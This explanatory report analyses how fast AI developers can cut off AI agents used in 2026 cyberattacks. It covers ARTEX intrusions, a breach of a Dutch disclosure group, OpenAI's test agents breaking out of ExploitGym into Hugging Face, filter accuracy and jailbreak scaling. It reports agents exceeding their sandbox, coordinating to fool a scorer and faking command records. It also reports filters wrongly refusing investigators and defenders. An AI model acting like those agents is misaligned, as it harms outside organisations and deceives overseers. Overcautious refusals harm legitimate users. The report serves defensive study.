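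The developer could still find it hard to shut the attacker out. ARTEX can hold keys from several providers, and it switches to another key when one runs out of quota or hits a rate limit. It would probably do the same after a ban. In the most significant campaign that Amazon recorded, agents stole keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys. That campaign could continue as long as the agents found new keys at least as fast as the owners cancelled old ones.

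A limit on how much text an account can process might help more. CrowdStrike found that in one ARTEX intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. A single key would need nearly two days to process that many under the limit in Sysdig's 2024 example, which was 500,000 tokens a minute in one region. But twenty keys could do it in under two and a half hours.

### What a ban can still prevent

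If an intrusion takes five minutes and the ban takes a day, the ban comes too late for the first victim but may protect many later ones. Its value therefore depends on how long the attacker would otherwise have continued.

The Chinese group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations over 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, or almost 13 a day if the break-ins were spread evenly. The table estimates what a ban would have achieved if the group had depended on one account that a developer could close.

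| Ban | Victims | Victims spared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 140 | 0 |
| After 7 days, no return | 89 | 51 |
| After 1 day, no return | 13 | 127 |
| After each day, new account an hour later | About 134 | About 6 |

A ban after a day would have prevented about 90 per cent of the break-ins if the group had stayed out, even though a day is hundreds of times longer than a five-minute intrusion. If the group had obtained a replacement account an hour after the ban, the ban would have prevented only about 4 per cent.

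The figure of 140 victims is also uncertain. About 70 per cent of the targets were either confirmed victims or organisations that CrowdStrike had moderate confidence the group had broken into. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity after the break-in at only nine organisations. If only those nine suffered serious harm, a permanent ban after a day would have spared about eight of them.

Victims also differ in value to an attacker. Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries and one European country's presidency. A spy who wanted one ministry's files would probably attack that ministry first, and a ban imposed after the theft would protect the other 199 organisations but make little difference to the spy. The spy reaches the saturation point with one success, whereas a criminal who sells stolen records gains from each new victim.

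Some attacks also leave time to save the current victim. JADEPUFFER searched for 15.5 hours, averaging about one successful operation every three minutes, which is slow enough for a person to do by hand. If most of that searching came before the deletions, a developer or cloud provider that recognised the attack within a few hours could have prevented most of the damage, and even a 12-hour review might have been fast enough. A review that started during the deletions would have been too slow to help, because they came about four seconds apart.

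None of this applies if attackers run a model on their own computers. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek offers its models for download. CrowdStrike's published findings don't establish whether the group ran a downloaded copy or used an online service, so it isn't clear that anyone could have banned the group.

Open-weights models are still less capable attackers than closed ones. In tests against a simulated company network, the closed models Mythos, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, took over the whole network in a 32-step attack, though nobody was defending it. Microsoft estimates that open-weights models are about seven months behind closed ones at organising such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). If this gap persists, good enforcement on the best closed models could keep their hacking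 abilities from many attackers for about seven months. Defenders could repair many flaws in that time. Verizon, an American telecoms company, found that in 2026 the median time to fully repair a flaw that hackers were already exploiting was 43 days.

### Where a Dutch victim lost time

On 21 September 2026, an AI agent attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer organisation that looks for security flaws and warns the people affected. The attackers used two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, the program DIVD used to manage support requests, to go from having no login to full control of the machine in seconds. They then copied data from other services. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers took volunteers' data.

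According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another nine hours to contain the attack. If these periods followed one another, the total was 28 hours and 19 minutes, and detection accounted for about 1 per cent of it. Halving the time to a first response would have saved nine and a half hours, compared with 19 minutes for instant detection. An agent working at ARTEX's rate of 1,500 commands an hour could run about 475 commands before detection and another 42,000 before containment.

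These figures may be wrong. The article gives no source for them, and they don't appear in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), which quotes several of DIVD's updates. Muncaster says DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September. If that is right and the attack began on 21 September, detection took about three days and was the longest delay. But DIVD first announced the attack around the same day, so the two dates may have been confused.

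If the timings are correct, most of the delay came after the alarm, in the victim's response, which did not involve closing an AI account. Most of the delay in AI developers' own enforcement also comes after the alarm. Nobody has named the model or established whether the agent belonged to a criminal or had strayed from a test of its hacking skills.

DIVD still limited the damage. It had divided its network into separate parts, which made it harder for the agent to spread, and its staff stopped the attackers from getting further in. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent spoiled its own attempt to intercept traffic by trying large numbers of passwords at the same time, and it explained its code in such detail that the investigators could more easily work out what it had done.

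### How common these attacks are

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers using programs designed for penetration testing had broken into some organisations' systems and disrupted others' services. The weaknesses they exploited weren't new, but according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the NCSC thought the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The attackers used either cheap open models or AI services bought through illegal resellers. A ban can't affect those using open models, and may only briefly inconvenience those using resellers.

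The NCSC didn't say how large the increase was. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which draws on TechCrunch, mentions only "several" incidents since September. The centre's latest annual figures stop just before the rise. It counted 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) put the previous year's total at 204. The recorded number fell by more than half while AI hacking tools were improving quickly. Neither article explains the fall, which could reflect a change in how the centre classifies attacks.

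CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a few days of October still to go. It doesn't say how many attempts failed, so these figures can't show how likely an attack is to succeed. Some of the increase may come from investigators learning what to look for. CrowdStrike learned how the four groups using Claude Code worked because they had left their files open on the internet, so the count may leave out more careful groups.

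The overall number of intrusions rose much less. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026), CrowdStrike's August report recorded an increase of about 4 per cent, down from 27 per cent the year before, even though CrowdStrike had started to include automated attacks. The August report came out before most of the known ARTEX attacks, so it can't show whether the agents are adding victims or replacing attacks people would have carried out anyway.

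South Korea's financial regulator reported 40 hacking incidents at 37 companies between 30 September and 3 November, a period that overlaps with the ARTEX thefts from Korean banks. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that the count includes all reported incidents, and nobody has shown that AI agents caused all 40. Amazon couldn't see many of the targets, so it couldn't confirm everything in the agents' campaign records either. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported credentials that didn't work, so an agent's claim of success is weak evidence until somebody checks with the victim.

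Some attacks failed. Amazon described a campaign against East Asian universities in which agents made several long, unsuccessful attempts, although in one case they discovered and exploited a new flaw. JADEPUFFER's attempts to delete databases in Azure failed because it used an unsupported version of the service, much the same mistake that the agent in the Key Vault case corrected in 28 seconds. Other deletions failed because the victim had locked the files.

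Attacks without AI agents can also be fast. CrowdStrike describes a phone-fraud group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, and doesn't mention an agent. The advantage of agents may be that they let one person attack many more organisations at once. People still make the decisive choices in most of the campaigns Microsoft has observed, according to IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* (2026). Vapor Panda's operator, for instance, kept sending the agents new instructions in Chinese, including one to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software.

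Agents can also help less skilled attackers. An Indonesian attacker in CrowdStrike's report knew little about security and relied on 819 sets of instructions for Claude Code that he had collected from public websites, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026). He still broke into several government sites. He sometimes had to tell the model manually to keep trying to get past a defence, so the attack still needed some of his attention.

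The agents' speed makes them easier to spot on a victim's network. Microsoft considers bursts of traffic at machine speed the surest sign of ARTEX, which does not disguise its activity by default. One group using it caused more than 151,000 failed logins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. The model's developer receives only the agent's requests to the model, so it may see none of this traffic.

A victim that recognises the burst can respond without knowing who the attacker is or which model they use. Microsoft recommends slowing the connection, planting fake credentials that raise an alarm when used, and giving the agent false evidence that it has succeeded so that it stops. Microsoft has seen such decoys reduce attack traffic, and they work equally well against an agent running on the attacker's own computer.

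## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. No customer had misused a model, so OpenAI had no account to ban, and the case offers little evidence about account enforcement. It is more useful for judging how quickly a developer notices what its models are doing at machine speed.

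In some ways OpenAI could stop its own agents more easily than a customer's. It owned the computers they ran on and the logs, and it could stop a run without warning anyone or hearing an appeal. But it had switched off the classifiers that check customers' requests for dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI said its monitoring of models' reasoning had also concentrated on internal coding work rather than this kind of research.

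### Nine days to find the source

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. The runs that led to the attack began on 7 July, and the agents reached the public internet the next day. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and on 10 July one of them found 14 working user credentials left exposed online.

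At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. The first confirmed command on one of the company's servers ran at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. They then downloaded four private code repositories before the company cut them off on Monday 13 July.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but not which model the agents used, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had reached any of its data.

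At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, more than eight days after the first leak, OpenAI received the alert that led it to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The alert was triggered because agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to find the connection, although Hugging Face would probably have asked about the server name eventually.

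The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the American law on computer crime. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

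### A few actions a minute

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and transcripts at its offices over six days. Two work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one works for Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

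Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute over almost four and a half days. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Dividing these over just the three days from 11 to 13 July would give about four a minute, which is too high because the record starts before the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals.

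| Day | Recorded actions | Average per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 |

On their busiest day, the agents took about five actions a minute, which eight people could have matched by each typing 40 commands an hour around the clock. A single ARTEX attack can run commands nearly five times as fast, and the thief with the stolen cloud account sent as many requests in about ten seconds as Hugging Face recorded in the whole attack. The agents did more than Hugging Face recorded, because it could count only the actions it recovered, and one action may start a script that does many things. Still, a rate limit strict enough to stop five actions a minute would also stop many ordinary users.

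Persistence probably mattered more than speed. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and it gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. It found that agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the board.

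Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had thought they were trying to steal the answers. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to stop once they found the datasets.

The message board made one agent's discovery available to all the others. Hugging Face's credentials appeared on it 26 minutes after the first leak, and hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in. Some agents with little of their budget left ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. Stopping a single agent would have set the group back very little.

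The attack seems to have slowed more when it lost many runs at once. A large share of the runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. Recorded actions fell by about half that day, before Hugging Face had cut off any agents. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended together, and they think a lack of useful results also contributed to the decline. The drop is still some evidence in favour of closing a whole network of accounts at once, as Anthropic tries to do with distillers.

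### How Hugging Face found the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. It says that combining several such signals exposed the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, the agents had at least 43 hours after the first leak before anyone recognised the attack, and Hugging Face then cut them off within about 14 hours.

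The agents had also done much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's staff then ran analysis agents over the full log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. A person reading one event a minute would need 283 hours, or about seven working weeks, to read 17,000 events. Quick analysis can limit further harm, since a company has to know which credentials an intruder has before it can replace them all.

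### Safety filters that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The investigators had to submit many real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from Zhipu, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

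The attacking agents didn't have this problem, because OpenAI had removed its filters for the test. Hugging Face didn't yet know the filters were off, but it noticed the imbalance and wrote that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy".

Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed its work. They came at the start of the log analysis, so they probably delayed the investigation more than they delayed cutting off the intruder. Refusals could do more harm if responders were still trying to find the intruder. Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack, which is much easier for a company that hosts AI models than for a hospital. It also stressed that it wasn't arguing against safety filters. A provider could exempt investigators whose identity it had checked in advance, but anyone who stole an investigator's account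 would get the exemption too.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs before the attack and failed to act on others. The table shows the time from each signal until OpenAI began to stop the runs on 19 July.

| Signal | OpenAI's response | Time until it began stopping the runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
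| About 26 May: a team saw an agent using a message board and going online without permission | None mentioned in its report | 54 days |
| 27 June: an alert about scanning inside the research network | Investigated and let the test continue | 22 days |
| 5 July: an alert after agents had overloaded an internal service | Rebuilt the service, restricted access and resumed tests on 7 July | 14 days |
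| 19 July: an alert about unusual use of internal access rights | Began stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The enforcement delay was therefore between five and a half hours and nearly eight weeks, depending on which signal OpenAI should have acted on. The June alert is the hardest to excuse. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or what its messages meant. OpenAI's staff already had the information, so a faster alarm would not have helped.

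The responders had an innocent explanation, since a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from runs that OpenAI started in July. But a closer look at the message board might have persuaded the company to keep its tests off for more than two days.

All three alerts came on a Saturday or a Sunday. Unlike the operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign, OpenAI's agents didn't take weekends off.

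Even the quickest of these responses left the agents time to do a lot. In the five and a half hours after the last alert, they read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and other secrets and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The complete shutdown took several more days. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A developer that can overlook a version of its own model may well also miss some of the accounts that an attacker is trying to hide.

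### A one-hour limit for future tests

OpenAI is now extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to cover tests like this one. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff who receive an urgent alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, by contrast, the run continued despite a real alert.

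If both steps took their full 30 minutes, agents working at the busiest day's average rate could take about 320 actions before the pause. The Hugging Face credentials would already be on the message board, since they got there in only 26 minutes. But the agents needed most of a day after the first leak to get administrator-level access, so a one-hour response could have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached this conclusion after studying the incident in detail, and the next incident may look different.

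OpenAI also checked the safeguards it uses for customers and found that they would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. They would therefore probably have raised an early alarm if a customer had openly asked a model to do the same work. The finding is weaker evidence that they would catch someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, because the ExploitGym tasks ask for an exploit outright.

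Reviewing agents' actions after the fact is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 on computing to study some 1,300 transcripts and run related experiments, or roughly $300 per transcript. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

At least 96 of the transcripts also showed clear signs that an agent had faked the record of a command or its result. The faked records the researchers found were only small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its scoring and monitoring systems read. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding, since OpenAI gave them the transcripts.

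### Incidents that took longer to surface

OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers nine days after the break-in, which is fast compared with two other cases from 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own tests that dated back to April, at least three months earlier, though it may have noticed them well before disclosing them. OpenAI learned only in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed on 18 June, 44 to 74 days earlier, and reported it on 10 September.

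Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of the break-in, which gave OpenAI an outside account to compare with its own evidence. A developer whose agents attack a less watchful target may have to discover the attack without outside help. At this attack's average rate, agents would take about 170,000 actions in 44 days.

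## Automatic blocking and automatic account restrictions

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off the filters that check its customers' requests for dangerous hacking. Those filters can block a request before an answer reaches the user. Blocking a request this way involves no enforcement delay, so the filters work as well against a script as against a person typing.

OpenAI strengthened these safeguards in stages during 2026. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first whose hacking ability it treated as "High", a level that requires extra protection. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first it rated "Critical". With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

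### Which steps need a person

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two automatic checks on each conversation. A fast classifier flags anything related to computer security and passes it to a slower model that reasons about the content. The second model sorts it into ordinary security work, high-risk work such as large-scale scanning, and plainly harmful actions such as stealing passwords. The system can then block the exchange or send the request to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the weaker model is GPT-5.2 and that customers can see which model answered. Showing this is fair to honest programmers, but it also lets attackers see which requests raised suspicion.

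In higher-risk cases, OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's internal activity as the model writes, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If the classifiers detect signs of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These users keep their accounts but get less help with work that could serve either attack or defence. This harms an innocent customer less than a ban would, so OpenAI can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

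A different monitor looks for agents that exceed their users' instructions, for example by deleting data nobody asked them to delete. It can pause or end a conversation automatically, but it runs alongside the agent, so some harmful actions may happen before it intervenes. It also can't pause a task whose requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, because it can't link those requests to each other.

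| Step | Who or what acts | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a request | The model | Before any harmful answer |
| Blocking a prompt or answer | Automatic filters | Before the user receives the blocked content |
| Pausing an agent that exceeds its instructions | Automatic monitor | During the task, possibly after some harm |
| Limiting an organisation's access to a cyber model | Automatic safeguards | Once suspicious activity passes a threshold, with a review afterwards |
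| Limiting one user of a business customer | A person, after warnings | After the review |
| Suspending or banning an account | Automated review, with people in certain cases | After repeated or serious flags |

When OpenAI limits an organisation's access before reviewing its activity, a slow review delays an innocent customer but does not help an attacker. If a person must review the case before OpenAI limits access, an attacker can keep sending requests during the review.

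### Blocking and suspending together

The thief with the stolen cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If somebody sent that many harmful requests through a filter that missed 0.1 per cent of them, about 200 would get through, and the novice in the earlier example needed only 90 answers. A person who typed 90 requests would have about a 9 per cent chance of getting at least one past the same filter.

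The filter would also have blocked about 199,800 requests, and each block is a reason to close the account. The earlier formula can combine the two defences. An account sends *m*/*p* requests before it draws enough flags and another *rD* during the enforcement delay. If the filter blocks a share *p* of them, the attacker receives

(1 − *p*)(*m*/*p* + *rD*)

answers on average. The table uses the earlier script, which sends ten requests a second, and again assumes that three flags trigger enforcement. The filter's accuracy and the delays are illustrative.

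| Harmful requests blocked | Cut-off after 1 second | Cut-off after 1 hour | Cut-off after 7 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.3 answers | 3,600 answers | 605,000 answers |
| 99.9% | 0.01 answers | 36 answers | 6,000 answers |

A mediocre filter with a one-second suspension lets through fewer answers than an excellent filter with a one-hour review. Combining an excellent filter with fast suspension works best, especially against someone with many accounts. Even if suspension were instant, an attacker could collect 90 answers with about 270 accounts against the 90 per cent filter, but would need about 30,000 against the 99.9 per cent filter, which is more than the 20,000 or so in the largest proxy network described earlier.

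OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.3-Codex are well below 99.9 per cent. OpenAI set the first classifier to catch at least 90 per cent of security-related content. On a set of difficult examples, the second model caught 77.8 per cent of the prompts and 88.8 per cent of the answers that it should have caught. OpenAI filled this set with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the filter probably misses a smaller share of ordinary harmful requests. But attackers also look for difficult examples, so the test may be a fair guide to how the filter performs against a skilled attacker.

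The model's own refusals stop some of what a filter would miss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built the tests to defeat its older models, although half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training.

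If a filter caught 90 per cent of what Astra failed to refuse, fewer than one request in 100 would get past both. This assumes that the model and the filter fail independently, but a prompt that misleads one may well mislead the other. OpenAI trains its biological safeguards separately from one another to reduce such shared failures.

### How rare failures add up

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 200 attempts at each request, it succeeded on 77.8 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75 per cent. A person making one attempt a minute would need three hours and 20 minutes to make 200 attempts, while a script making ten a second would need 20 seconds.

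Account enforcement could greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. If every failed attempt counted as a flag and three flags triggered an immediate suspension, that chance would be only about 2 per cent on each account. With a longer delay before suspension, the script would regain most of its advantage, because it could make all 200 attempts before a person opened the case.

The institute's testers were also unusually skilled. In a separate exercise, OpenAI's outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the second model and found six complete universal jailbreaks, or one for every 229 hours. Less skilled groups spent more time and reported none.

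The chance of getting a harmful answer varies from one prompt to another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a particular model would give harmful information in response. To save computation, they mostly calculated how likely the model was to produce a specific harmful text or keyword, instead of generating and reading thousands of answers.

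If the prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, and someone sends each of them once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The chance therefore grows with volume even if each *p* is tiny. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and that the highest probability tends to be greater in a larger set of prompts. If *q* is the highest probability among *n* prompts, −log *q* falls roughly as a power of *n*.

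For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the worst of 10,000 works one time in a thousand. The hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent of the success rate, from −6 to −3. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, to −1.5, so the worst of a million prompts would work about 3 per cent of the time.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Their main method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It underestimated it 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The errors are large, but a developer that tests a thousand prompts and sees no harmful answers could still get a useful warning about what a hundred thousand might produce.

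The study tested Claude models from 2024 without separate filters, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt their prompts to the results, so we can't use its figures to estimate how often a filter misses a request in 2026. The pattern still suggests that an average miss rate of 0.1 per cent could be misleading. An attacker who sends 200,000 different requests might get 200 unrelated answers, or might discover one wording that works reliably. Once they have that wording, most of their later requests would raise no flags, so neither the filter nor a suspension based on flags would stop them.

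OpenAI's automated searches found further gaps in Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI then addressed. An outsider running such a search would probably trigger many flags before finding a gap, so the best time to suspend the account automatically is during the search. After the search succeeds, the developer depends on reviewing requests afterward to find the ones that got through, and on repairing the gap for every account.

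### Innocent customers

A filter that catches more attackers usually also stops more innocent people. On the difficult test for GPT-5.3-Codex, only 37.1 per cent of the prompts and 24.1 per cent of the answers that the second model flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI accepted these false alarms because it wanted to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. These percentages don't apply to everyday traffic, where most requests are easier to classify but harmful ones are also much rarer.

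If OpenAI suspended every account after one such flag, it could shut out more defenders than attackers. It therefore records strikes against each account and has experts review some cases. False alarms add to the reviewers' work, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can delay the detection of malicious users. A more sensitive filter can therefore block more requests immediately but slow the rest of enforcement.

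Even a very low error rate affects many people on a large service. If a company with 1.2 billion weekly users wrongly suspended 0.001 per cent of them, it would shut out 12,000 people. Anthropic's reversals on appeal in the first half of 2026 equalled almost 0.4 per cent of its bans. Many people who lose an account by mistake probably never appeal, so the true error rate may be higher.

Honest customers who automate their requests also face a higher risk of wrongful suspension than those who type them. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and the developer suspends anyone who draws three flags in a day. Someone who types 30 requests in a day has about a one in 250,000 chance of being suspended that day. For a customer whose coding agent sends 500, the chance is about one in 70. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt harmless long-running agent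 tasks, including work with no obvious connection to security.

The developer could reduce this unfairness by measuring the share of a customer's requests that are flagged instead of the number. The agent's owner would then not be penalized merely for sending more requests. However, an attacker could keep the share low by sending thousands of harmless requests along with a few dangerous ones.

SecureBio, the biosecurity research organisation, measured the same trade-off in tests of biological requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent. Anthropic's test of rapid retraining showed a similar trade-off.

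A filter can block almost all of a legitimate customer's security work without closing the account. Security specialists often write a program, called a proof-of-concept exploit, to show that a flaw is real and needs fixing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. For authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. A defender without approved access would therefore fail at most such work with Astra. Hugging Face's investigators had a similar problem when commercial models refused to analyse their attack logs.

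Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, have used its public code repository to report dozens of false alarms from earlier safeguards. His personal blog is a weak source, and dozens of complaints can't establish an error rate, since many customers who got a weaker model may not have noticed or reported it.

### How defenders get access

OpenAI announced a separate access route for defenders in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. At first, any logged-in user could do high-risk security work with GPT-5.3-Codex, but anyone who did a lot of it had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI still monitors verified users, who can lose access if they frequently ask for help with plainly harmful actions.

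The same programme let customers recover access after OpenAI had moved them to the weaker model. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could cause the system to redirect all of an account's requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. *Cyber Safety* describes OpenAI's plan to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests. An innocent customer who was flagged would then lose one good answer instead of all of them, but a suspected attacker could keep trying.

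OpenAI's API customers can contact support if they think the company has wrongly limited their access and they can't wait for the seven-day period to end. OpenAI's instructions don't give a deadline for a reply. A correct decision after a few days could be nearly useless to a security team in the middle of an attack.

For Astra, OpenAI is expanding defenders' access in stages, starting with a small group of testers. Each member of an approved organisation must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue. For API customers, approval covers only a named organisation, project and model, and a more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, customers must list the network addresses they will send requests from. A stolen key for that model would probably be much less useful to a thief than an ordinary cloud key, which works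 from anywhere.

Verification still carries a risk, because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI lists stolen trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and acknowledges that an attacker might pass its identity checks or a banned user might return under a new name. Monitoring therefore has to continue after an account is approved.

### What computer worms required

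Computer security researchers faced a similar race more than 20 years ago. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code-Red began to spread and infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. Repairs were much slower, and the flaw the worm used remained on most of the affected computers for over two weeks.

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) calculated how quickly an automatic defence would have to act to contain such a worm. Its results are estimates from simulations using data from the Code-Red outbreak, not measurements of a defence in use. It compared two methods. One blocks all traffic from each infected computer, much as a ban closes an account. The other blocks traffic that contains the worm, whichever computer sends it, more like a filter trained to recognise a jailbreak.

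| Attempts per second by each infected computer | Time to block infected computers | Time to block the worm's content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, as with Code-Red | Under 20 minutes | Under 2 hours |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | Not stated | 2 minutes |

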